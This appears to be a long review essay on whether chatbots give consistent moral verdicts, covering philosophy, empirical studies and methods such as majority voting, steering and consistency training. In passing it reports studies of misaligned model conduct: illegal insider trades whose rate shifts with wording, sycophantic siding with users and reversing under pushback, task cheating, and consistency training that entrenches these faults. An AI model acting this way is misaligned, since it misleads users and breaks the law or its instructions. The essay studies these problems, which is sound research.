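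If uptake is normally 30 percentage points and seeing a contradiction halves it, the experiment would need about 700 people in each of the two groups being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if each person judged several dilemmas.

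## Whether consistency should count as an alignment property

AI alignment means making AI systems act in line with human values, intentions or norms. People use "consistency" to mean at least four different things, which complicates making it part of this definition. The table illustrates the four meanings with a user who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam.

| What stays the same | How a chatbot could fail |
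|---|---|
| The verdict on a rerun | It answers "report her" to one user and "don't" to another who typed the same words |
| The verdict under irrelevant rewording | It changes its verdict when the friend's name changes |
| The stated principles | It writes that honesty always comes before loyalty, and elsewhere that loyalty always comes before honesty |
| The verdict under pushback | It reverses itself when the user replies "Are you sure?" |

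A chatbot can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, with random sampling turned off, a model gives nearly the same answer on every rerun, but changing the friend's name could still reverse its verdict.

Firmness is desirable only when the user pushes back without giving a new reason. "Are you sure?" gives no reason to change a verdict, but if the user adds that the friend has already confessed to the teacher, a chatbot that stuck to its verdict would be stubborn.

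### Treating like cases alike

The oldest argument for consistency is that a fair judge treats like cases alike. The British philosopher R. M. Hare developed a version of this idea, called universalizability, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He argued that anyone who calls an act wrong must say the same of any other act that resembles it in all relevant respects, whoever is involved.

In Hare's best-known example, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to imprison debtors, and B would like to imprison A. But if B thinks creditors ought to imprison people who don't pay, B must accept that C ought to imprison B. Most people in B's position would rather give up the principle.

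A chatbot that tells both people in a quarrel that they are right fails this test, because its verdict depends on who is asking. So does one that gives opposite verdicts when the same prompt is repeated or reworded. Nokhiz and colleagues point out that the major moral theories all presuppose some stability of this kind. Deontologists care about impartiality, consequentialists need a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethicists value integrity of character.

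Universalizability leaves open which differences between cases are relevant, and it allows detailed rules as well as simple ones. "Never lie" is more general than "never lie, except to spare a confused patient pointless grief", but both are universal because they apply to everyone. A chatbot can therefore draw fine distinctions between cases and still be consistent, as long as it draws the same ones every time.

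One objection is that the principle applies only to a single judge. When two priests give opposite advice, neither has contradicted himself, and two runs of a model may be more like two priests because they share no memory. But both runs come from the same model, which the company offers under one name, so users have good reason to think they are consulting one adviser.

The philosopher Peter Winch raised a different objection in *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965). Winch discussed the captain in Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, who has a sailor hanged under military law despite believing him innocent before God. Winch concluded that he could not have done the same, but that this did not make the captain wrong. If Winch is right, two people can face the same choice and rightly decide differently, because each finds out what they can live with. This may be true of people who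 have to act, but it doesn't justify inconsistency in a chatbot, which advises others and doesn't have to live with the result.

### Verdicts by lot

Inconsistency may also be unfair to users. If a chatbot tells one person to apologize and another with the same story to stand firm, the advice each of them gets depends on luck. This objection applies mainly when the same prompt gets different answers on different runs, although a user's choice of wording is partly luck too.

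In the study of patients who need the same kidney, most models recommended choosing the recipient at random. Many people would agree that this is fair, since both patients have a claim to the only kidney. That reason for drawing lots doesn't apply to advice, because a chatbot can give its best answer to one user without taking it away from another.

Users also can't see that a chatbot's advice depends partly on chance. They see only a verdict and a fluent argument for it, so they may mistake the result for a considered judgment, as a couple who tossed a coin to choose a holiday would not.

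Much of the harm may therefore come from not telling users that the chatbot could have given a different verdict. If both verdicts are reasonable, each user has received decent advice, but its confident wording has misled them about how well supported it is.

### Whether an inconsistent model has values at all

Nokhiz and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that developers need to ensure a model's moral commitments are coherent before aligning them with human values. If a model can't consistently reproduce its own commitments, they argue, aligning them becomes "a moving target". Their argument is mainly about contradictions among the principles a model states. The contradiction rates they measured in small models support it only weakly, but it could still be right.

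Libert and colleagues make a similar argument about verdicts rather than stated principles. People disagree about whether AI systems should be aligned with the operator's intentions, the result of a vote, or principles that everyone could accept. Whatever the goal, a model has to give the same verdict when the relevant facts are the same, and be able to change its verdict when those facts change. Libert and colleagues call this a "floor" for alignment. They conclude that current AI agents are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply."

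Their minimum standard includes more than stability. In some versions of the chemical leak, for example, a manager has given permission to intervene and everyone involved wants the agent to do so. The agent then has no reason to wait, so a coherent one should intervene. The overall score is the geometric mean of four scores, so a model that scores zero on any one of them gets zero overall.

The best evidence for this concern comes from the insider-trading scenario, where rewording changed the rate of illegal trades by up to 88.7 percentage points. A company that tested only the wording with the low rate could release the model believing that it rarely breaks the law.

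This is a good reason to care about wording variance, but it doesn't show that inconsistent models have no values to align. A model that answers "for" in 80% of runs, whatever the wording, has a stable tendency that developers can measure and change. Models also tend to be inconsistent on close calls and predictable on clear cases. People contradict themselves on hard dilemmas too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values.

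### Right answers and right reasons

Consistency can also be evidence of how a model reached its verdict. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). "You can perform well but not understand," said Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site.

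In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) similarly describe competence as the ability to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons. They add that a competent system must also constrain its behavior accordingly, which matters most for AI agents.

Researchers can test for competence by changing one detail at a time and checking which changes affect the verdict. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no moral difference. A competent model should therefore change its verdict for the party but not for the weekday. If the weekday does change the verdict, the moral argument in the model's answer can't be the whole explanation for it.

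A model that ignores the weekday could still lack competence. Its training data may contain the standard dilemmas many times, along with what experts wrote about them, so the model may just be reproducing the usual answer. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests with cases that are not in any model's training data. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to vary the answer format, because some models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

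Testers can measure consistency without deciding which moral answers are right. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Most compare models' answers with a supposedly correct one, although reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. Snoswell and colleagues recommend assessing whether answers are reasonable and consistent instead. Both qualities should be assessed, because consistency is much easier to measure and testers could easily neglect reasonableness.

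### A model can be consistently wrong

The simplest argument against valuing consistency is that a consistent model may give bad advice every time. This applies to all four kinds of consistency. Firmness can make the problem worse, because a user who spots the mistake will find it harder to get a better answer.

Making a model more consistent magnifies whatever tendency it already has, such as favoring inaction or siding with the person who asks. Suppose a dilemma has two possible verdicts, one of them right, and developers make a model always give its most common verdict. If the model gave the right verdict in 80% of runs before the change, every user now gets it, but if it did so in only 40% of runs, no user does.

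Libert and colleagues can fairly reply that they meant consistency only as a minimum requirement, and that developers still have to choose the right verdicts. But the example shows that meeting this requirement can make a model worse in the meantime. A model that is right 40% of the time is better for users than one that is always wrong, although testers can catch and correct the latter more easily.

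### Dilemmas with two defensible answers

Some moral questions may not have a single right answer. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that people can face real dilemmas even if their principles are consistent.

Marcus compared moral principles to the rules of a card game. Two players each turn over a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. When a red ace meets a black two, the two rules give different winners. But the rules are still consistent, because with a lucky deal the players could follow both throughout the game. In the same way, "keep your promises" and "help people in danger" are consistent principles, even if someone may one day be unable to follow both.

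Even a single principle can lead to a dilemma. If identical twins are in danger and a rescuer can reach only one, the duty to save lives doesn't determine which one to save.

A chatbot that identifies two conflicting duties in one case may be describing the case accurately. A test that uses formal logic to look for contradictions among a model's principles can easily misclassify this as incoherence, because many systems of logic don't allow conflicting obligations.

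Marcus's argument also suggests that two opposite verdicts on the same dilemma can both be free of mistakes. The rescuer could save either twin without choosing wrongly. But the rescuer has to pick one, while a chatbot can explain every time that both choices are defensible and give the reasons for each. If it tells one user that honesty clearly requires reporting the friend and another that loyalty clearly forbids it, at least one of those answers is overstated.

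AI agents are more like the rescuer. An agent at a leaking chemical plant can't avoid the decision by describing both sides, because waiting is also a choice. Libert and colleagues deliberately gave each scenario two defensible options and scored models only on how coherently they chose. This seems reasonable, since the people who work at the plant need to know what the agent will do.

Marcus herself thought people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts come up less often. For the chemical plant, this could mean deciding in advance who may order an intervention when the manager can't be reached.

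### Answers that reflect a range of views

If reasonable people disagree, perhaps a chatbot's answers should reflect that. Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), describe three ways in which a model could do so:

- In Overton pluralism, every answer presents the range of reasonable views.
- In steerable pluralism, the model can answer from a particular perspective, such as that of a religion, when someone asks for it.
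- In distributional pluralism, the model's answers over many runs match the distribution of views in some population.

Distributional pluralism conflicts with giving the same verdict on a rerun. If 60% of a country's population would report the friend who cheated, the model should recommend reporting in 60% of runs. A model working as intended would then give two users opposite verdicts 48% of the time.

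This makes sense if a researcher wants to simulate an opinion survey. It makes much less sense for personal advice, because someone who sees one answer learns nothing about the other views.

The other two forms are compatible with consistency. A chatbot with Overton pluralism can give everyone the same overview, and one with steerable pluralism changes its answer only when the requested perspective changes. So pluralism is a good argument against forcing a single verdict on every dilemma, but not for choosing verdicts at random. Developers still have to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

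Cultural differences make consistency harder to judge. Haas and colleagues note that norms vary between countries, and suggest that developing tests of moral competence for different cultures may require a joint global effort. A model that gives different advice about caring for elderly parents in Seoul and in Stockholm may be responding to a relevant difference, so a test that counted every such change as an inconsistency would be too strict.

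### Responding to context

Good judgment depends on the details of a case, so a model can also be too consistent. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measured how strongly 22 models respond to details known to affect people's moral judgments. They used 302 of the hard scenarios from MoralChoice, in which breaking a moral rule could do some good. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

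The researchers had GPT-4o write up to three altered versions of each scenario. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. Another described the suffering vividly, for example with mentions of terrified screams. The third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so the hostages became "your family". Each model answered every version 60 times to average out the effects of chance and the form of the question.

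Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, an explicitly stated benefit had the largest effect.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. People were 12.2 points more willing to break the rule when the scenario involved someone close, 10.5 points when it described suffering vividly, and 8.3 points when it spelled out a benefit. The models' average effects ranked in the reverse order. But if the versions were spread evenly, each got only about 33 answers per scenario, so the differences between the three human figures could be due to chance.

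Sauter and Schirmer also report that models which agree with people about the original scenarios don't necessarily respond to changes in them as people do. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the scenarios, and a small open model, OpenHermes, agreed on only 35%. But when the suffering became more vivid, OpenHermes's shifts matched people's slightly better, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. That comparison is weak because, with 20 scenarios, a measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Still, a test that uses only the original scenarios can't show how a model will respond when the details change.

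It is harder to say whether the models should have changed their verdicts. A strict utilitarian would say that the lives of a user's family count no more than strangers' lives, so the shift toward saving them is a bias. Many other people believe in special duties to family and would call it good judgment. It is even less clear that vivid descriptions should change a verdict, since the researchers tried to keep the outcomes the same. If mentioning screams changes the verdict without changing the facts, this could count as wording variance.

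The survey can't settle the question, because people's judgments are biased too. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that the right amount of sensitivity depends on the use. A legal system may have to apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant may need to consider relationships and feelings.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) found signs of the opposite fault. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a broken promise and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. A language model then sorted more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which range from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

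The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage was almost the same for every dilemma, ranging from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues suspect that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism". In their view, a system that responds identically to different problems isn't reasoning about them.

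That conclusion goes too far, because the stage describes the type of argument, not its content or the verdict. A person who appealed to human dignity in all six dilemmas would also get the same stage each time, even if they considered each case carefully and reached six different kinds of answer.

Kasat and colleagues also found that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, combined higher-stage arguments with choices that seemed to fit a lower stage. If so, their verdicts don't follow from their stated principles, and rerunning the models wouldn't reveal this if the mismatch were the same every time. But Kohlberg's stages were meant to classify reasons, not choices. Someone at any stage can defend either stealing or not stealing the drug in the Heinz dilemma, so it is unclear what would make a choice low-stage.

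### Random or uniform influence

Consistency also affects how a chatbot influences society as a whole. In the first trolley experiment, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge after ChatGPT's advice to make the sacrifice, and 25% approved after its advice against. If a chatbot recommends the sacrifice with probability q, the share of users who approve should be

approval = 25% + 38% × q

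If nobody moves against the advice, 38% of people judge according to whichever advice they get. Two draws give opposite advice with probability 2q(1 − q), so the share of all people whose judgment would differ between two draws is

38% × 2q(1 − q)

| How often the chatbot recommends the sacrifice | People who approve | People who would judge differently after a second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25% | 0% |
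| Half the time | 44% | 19% |
| 80% of the time | 55% | 12% |
| Always | 63% | 0% |

With a consistent chatbot, the advice users get doesn't depend on chance, but it sways them all in the same direction. In the footbridge dilemma, a minority of users favor pushing the man if the chatbot recommends it at random half the time, and a clear majority do if it always recommends it.

Whether random advice is worse than consistent advice depends partly on what people would have thought without advice, which the experiment did not measure. Suppose 44 out of 100 people would have approved of the sacrifice. A chatbot that picks its advice by coin toss then changes about 19 people's judgments, half in each direction, so overall opinion stays the same. A chatbot that always recommends the sacrifice also changes about 19 people's judgments, but all toward approval.

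The individuals may be affected about equally, since in both cases 19 people end up with a view they would not otherwise have had. Across society, the effects of random advice partly cancel out, while those of uniform advice add up. This difference matters most for questions that people decide together, such as whether to legalize assisted dying. A company that makes its chatbot consistent on such a question gains influence over the result, even if it only wanted to fix a technical flaw.

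Uniform influence is at least easier to notice. Anyone can find out which side a consistent chatbot takes by asking it a few times, and can then object. If the advice varies, the company can answer any complaint with an example of the opposite advice.

Randomness isn't a reliable safeguard against uniform influence either, because real models rarely split their verdicts evenly. A chatbot that recommends the sacrifice 80% of the time produces a majority in favor of it, and 12% of people would still judge differently if the chatbot's answer were drawn again.

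Both problems are smaller if people follow the advice less. The 38-point figure is probably too high, and uptake in Wolff's experiment was only 8 to 10 points. With an uptake of 10 points, a chatbot that chose its advice by coin toss would make 5% of people judge differently after a second draw, and one that switched from always opposing the sacrifice to always recommending it would change the judgments of 10%. A chatbot that presents both sides without a verdict might influence judgments even less, but the trolley experiments did not test this.

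### What developers want their chatbots to do

OpenAI released a new version of the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, on October 29, 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the models may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and they shouldn't tell people what they want to hear. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that users can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user prefers.

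The rule against guessing is the most relevant to consistency. If models followed it, a conservative and a progressive user with the same dilemma would get the same answer unless one of them asked for something else. This is close to steerable pluralism with an objective default.

OpenAI also wants to avoid paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think it over, but should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as their decision. In moral advice, this would mean pointing out reasons the user has overlooked and letting them decide.

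Other rules make two users more likely to get different answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already allowed a user's history and other contextual cues to override some default instructions, and the new version includes guidance on using past chats and memories. Using a user's history is sensible when it includes relevant facts, such as an earlier fight with the same brother, but it also gives irrelevant details another way to influence the verdict.

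OpenAI also argued for consistency in the 2025 version. It explained that models could in theory work out many answers from general principles, but that doing so in the moment makes their behavior less predictable, so it wrote down default answers instead. It told models to default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking rules conflict. A rule like this gives the same result every time, but it isn't morally neutral, since inaction in the switch version of the trolley problem means letting five people die.

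Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution*, which plays a central role in training, describes the values and character the company wants its chatbot, Claude, to have. In a summary, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that handles real decisions with nuance and sensitivity, including when it is uncertain what is right. On contested political and social questions, Anthropic asks in the constitution for "professional reticence", which a Lawfare article explains as presenting balanced perspectives instead of advocating one.

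Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules should be easier to apply consistently, at least in the cases they cover. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Verdicts vary most in those cases. An approach based on judgment may handle unforeseen cases better, but it gives testers less to check the answer against.

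Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. Even if the models always followed a rule of reticence on political questions, many inconsistencies would remain, since most dilemmas people bring to a chatbot aren't political. A chatbot could stay balanced on abortion and still tell one user to apologize for skipping a brother's wedding and another that there is nothing to apologize for.

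## Ways to reduce inconsistency or make it visible

Written rules don't stop a chatbot's verdicts from varying, but the company that runs it has other options. The simplest ones change only how the software gets an answer from the model.

### Lower temperature and majority voting

Suppose a chatbot recommends reporting the friend who cheated in 70% of runs, so that two users get opposite verdicts 42% of the time. The operator could run the question five times in the background and show only the most common verdict. The chance that at least three of the five runs are "for" is

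10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 84%

Two users would then disagree 27% of the time. Lowering the temperature takes less computation and can reduce disagreement about as much. For one-word answers, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 also raises the share of "for" from 70% to 84%.

| Share of runs "for" | Two users disagree, single run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 48% | 42% |
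| 70% | 42% | 27% | 3% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | almost 0% |

Voting helps least on the closest calls, where verdicts vary most. It also hides that variation from users. If a model gives the same verdict 70% of the time, about 44% of the answers chosen by a five-way vote would come from a three-to-two split, but users would see the same confident text as after a unanimous vote. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, a 2025 study of real-life dilemmas, found that models already tend toward the majority opinion and miss much of the range of human judgments. With voting, users would see the minority view even less often.

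Neither remedy removes a bias that comes from the wording, and voting can make it worse by strengthening whichever answer each wording already favors. For example, a model might favor an option in 30% of runs when asked whether it approves, but in 90% when asked whether it opposes. Two users who ask in these different ways would get incompatible advice 66% of the time from single runs and 83% of the time from majority votes over five runs.

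A better version would spread the votes over several wordings, including balanced question forms. The user's own wording would then matter much less, though someone would still have to decide which wordings are morally equivalent. The calculations here cover only the model's behavior, and there seems to be no experiment on how people respond to an answer chosen by vote.

### Longer reasoning

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026), by the independent researcher Sai Sourabh Madur, compared five models with reasoning switched on and off (for Gemini, set to low and minimal). Each model judged 100 scenarios three times per setting. The set included ten scenarios in two wordings each and ten more in three versions that described the people differently, for example as an immigrant or a citizen.

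| Without → with reasoning | Same verdict for both wordings | Conflicting verdicts across descriptions | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 9 of 10 | 1 → 1 of 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 532 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 | 2,639 |

Reasoning did not make any model more stable under rewording. The models had little room to improve, and with ten pairs, a difference of one could easily be due to chance. The results for different descriptions of people are more encouraging, since conflicts became rarer in three models and more common in none, but the total only fell from nine of 50 sets to five.

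"Reasoning" also meant very different things. Claude wrote the equivalent of a sentence or two, while Qwen wrote several pages.

Reasoning may bring different models closer together on hard cases. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. On the other 79, four verdicts that had been unanimous now had one dissenting model. Some of both changes would be expected by chance, because Madur sorted the scenarios by how much the models had disagreed the first time.

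These results are slightly more favorable than those on the Reddit dilemmas, where reasoning barely reduced the effect of changed instructions in closely related models. Neither study tested whether users benefit.

### Instructions and steering

Telling a model to be objective can backfire. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting obligations to family, friends and work. They then reframed each case by emphasizing certain values, stressing immediate or distant consequences, or describing an option more vividly.

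Llama 3.1 8B changed 28.6% of its decisions after the reframing. When the researchers instructed it to evaluate the case objectively, it changed 50.7%. Choosing randomly between two options would change about 50% of decisions, so the instruction seems to have disrupted the model's decisions more generally. Asking for reasons before the decision also made all three models change more of their decisions.

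The researchers had more success with a method that adjusts the model's internal activity as it reads the question. The method gives the model an added instruction to rely on its core values, pushes the activity in a direction recorded when the model described its own values, and removes the components that had reacted most to urgency and vividness. Llama's rate fell to 13.2%, Qwen's fell from 32.3% to 21.1%, and Mistral's fell from 21.9% to 18.2%.

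Plain paraphrases changed roughly 18% to 23% of Llama's decisions, so part of the original problem was ordinary sensitivity to wording. Some of the reframings may also have altered the case. One turns a post with "harmful ideology" into "a contested idea", and a careful judge could reasonably treat the two differently. Users can't apply the method themselves because it requires access to the model's internals. Hwang and colleagues tested it only on models.

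### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to ignore irrelevant details. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a "clean" prompt and a "wrapped" version that adds a misleading cue. The model first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes the same answer more likely in response to the wrapped one, by minimizing

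loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the model's answer to the clean prompt. In a moral case, the clean prompt could be the story about the cup of tea, and the wrapped one the same story with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" at the end. Nobody has to write a correct answer, which is an advantage when people disagree about what it would be. A second version of the method matches the model's internal activity on the two prompts instead of its words.

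Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user had suggested, without making them worse at the original questions, which were factual and multiple-choice. The researchers also tested disguised harmful requests, but not moral verdicts.

Moral questions would be harder to train on. The narrator's closing remark in the tea story might be an irrelevant cue, or it might reveal something about how he behaved. When two people each describe their quarrel, neither account can serve as the clean version.

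*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes a training method that doesn't need a clean prompt. The model answers several wordings of a question and is trained toward its own majority answer. Agreement across wordings improved on 11 datasets, and the gains extended to wordings not used in training. As with voting, the majority answer can be wrong, in which case the training reinforces the error.

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) rewarded a small Llama model for giving equally informative answers to equivalent prompts about jobs and investments. Some prompts differed only in the user's gender. The answers varied less, but equal informativeness is too weak a goal for moral advice, because "report her" and "don't report her" can be equally informative.

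*MoralReason* (2025) aims to train models to apply a chosen moral framework to unfamiliar cases. This could make their principles more predictable, but someone has to choose the framework, and irrelevant wording could still affect how the model applies it.

### When consistency training reinforces a fault

Training a model on its own answers is risky if those answers are bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced cheating on tasks but usually increased sycophancy. Depending on the method, 12% to 42% of runs made the models less sycophantic.

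They give a simple condition for whether it helps to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, such as the one the model is most confident in. Selection makes the model better if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be bad. If they are more likely to be bad, selection makes the model worse, and choosing from more answers strengthens the effect. In their experiments, however, much of the improvement in other faults came from retraining the model on its own answers, even without selection.

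Africa and Mani's results conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, probably because Africa and Mani began with models that already had a fault built in. Irpan and colleagues' method relies on the model answering well when the misleading cue is absent, and the faulty models' own answers were a poorer guide.

Their test of sycophancy used arithmetic, with users who suggested a wrong greatest common divisor. Still, they expect consistency training to reinforce stable faults and weaken fragile ones. Siding with the person who asks is a stable fault in current chatbots, so the training would probably reinforce it.

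De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran the closest test on moral verdicts, although they rewarded good arguments rather than consistency. Their training made the model's verdicts more consistent but did not make it less sycophantic. Users would also have received advice that sounded more confident, even though the model's judgment had not improved. The share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, and words such as "must" and "should" became more common.

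The same researchers got even more consistent verdicts without training by adding four selected examples to the prompt. Reversing the options then changed 2.1% of verdicts, and the model sided with both parties in 26.8% of conflicts instead of 45.3%. But it accepted the assumptions in the user's question in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%. It also called 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5.

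### Declining to judge and giving both sides

Krügel and colleagues proposed that chatbots should not give moral advice, because they are not moral agents. In their view, a chatbot would ideally present arguments on both sides and add a caveat. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a similar policy for personal decisions. If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons instead of answering.

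This only works if the chatbot recognizes the dilemma. Krügel and colleagues warn that users wouldn't notice if it missed one, and that people can get around its rules. Recognition can be unreliable even for the trolley problem, since GPT-4o's caution disappeared when the prompt described the scene instead of naming the problem.

A chatbot that declines to give a verdict only some of the time creates a new inconsistency. If it declines in 80% of runs, there is a 32% chance that exactly one of two users asking the same question gets a verdict. That user may also take the missing caveat as a sign that the question is easy.

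A chatbot that always declines to judge can't tell users when they have clearly treated someone badly, and an adviser should be able to do that. Chatbots already tell users this less often in free-form advice than in tests with fixed labels.

Giving both sides is more helpful than refusing, but the answer can still favor one side through the order or strength of its arguments. Users may not notice, just as participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* did not notice that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. The answer may also leave out important considerations. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models rely on a narrower set of values than people do when explaining their judgments.

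A chatbot doesn't necessarily lose people's trust by giving a balanced answer instead of taking their side, though the evidence is limited. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or stayed balanced. Their average trust rating was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeable one and 4.56 for the opposing one.

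Two participants considered the opposing chatbot unreliable because it changed its position. One complained that "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". This suggests that some users trust a chatbot less when they see it change its position, but the experiment was about discussion, not moral advice, and people's trust in advice is a poor guide to how much it influences them.

*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) studied people making a big life decision. Its assistant helped them reflect, and if they asked for a recommendation, it told them it could not give advice. The study compared two versions of the assistant that both declined, so it can't show whether people decide better without a recommendation.

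A long list of viewpoints may not help much either. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) argues that chatbots that present many perspectives tend to leave users unsure why the answers differ or which to believe. In the case of the friend who cheated, a chatbot might help more by explaining that the case for reporting her is much stronger if another student would lose a scholarship because of her grade. The user could then apply the arguments to facts the chatbot doesn't know.

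### Reporting a split verdict

An operator could tell users when a chatbot's answers differ between runs, with a message such as "I answered this question ten times and recommended reporting your friend in seven." This would show users that the verdict was not settled, which a majority vote would hide.

The split shown to users would also vary. If 70% of the chatbot's answers favor reporting her, a sample of ten will contain between four and nine such answers in 96% of cases, so one user might see a majority against reporting her and another might see near-unanimous support for it. With 100 runs, the figure would usually be between 61 and 79, but running a model 100 times for each question would be expensive.

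A system could use less compute by running the question five times and warning the user only if the verdicts differ. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time, 41% of users would see the warning. There would therefore be a 48% chance that only one of two users would be warned.

Users may also misread seven out of ten as a 70% chance that reporting the friend is right, or as a sign that 70% of people would do it. And if all ten runs use the user's own wording, they may agree only because that wording favors one answer. The runs should include different wordings and, for a quarrel, the other person's point of view, as far as the chatbot can reconstruct it.

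No study seems to have tested how users respond when a chatbot tells them that its answers to a moral question are split. When Swoopes and colleagues showed people several full answers, trust ratings did not change measurably, but a short summary of the split might have a different effect.

### Teaching users about chatbots and ethics

Since people followed advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot, Krügel and colleagues consider better digital literacy the best remedy. They suggest that users learn to ask a chatbot for alternative arguments.

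Asking for the other side would at least expose users to reasons they had not considered. It could also sway them a second time, as the many reversed verdicts in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* suggest. A user who always asks for a counterargument may end up agreeing with whichever argument came last. Users would notice such a change more easily if they wrote down their judgment before asking.

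Users asking about a quarrel could start a new conversation and tell the story as the other person would. This is probably a better check than repeating the question, because a chatbot that sides with the asker will usually do so every time.

In the 2025 version of their follow-up study, the same three researchers added that people also need ethical literacy. They suspect that people follow advice to escape a hard choice, and someone who understands how a language model works may still want that escape. Practice in reasoning about dilemmas might help more, but the researchers did not test any training.

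The closest thing to a trial of such training is the experiment with factual questions, in which a short video about language models made people warier of self-contradictory answers but not of consistent ones. Good training should have this effect, but someone who gets a single well-argued verdict on a family quarrel sees no contradiction to respond to.

A trial could randomly assign people to a lesson in digital literacy, practice with ethical dilemmas, or neither. Everyone would then receive a chatbot's moral advice for or against the same option, backed by either good or weak reasons. Successful training would reduce the influence of weakly supported advice while leaving people open to good reasons. If training reduced the influence of well-supported and weakly supported advice equally, it would only have taught people to distrust chatbots.
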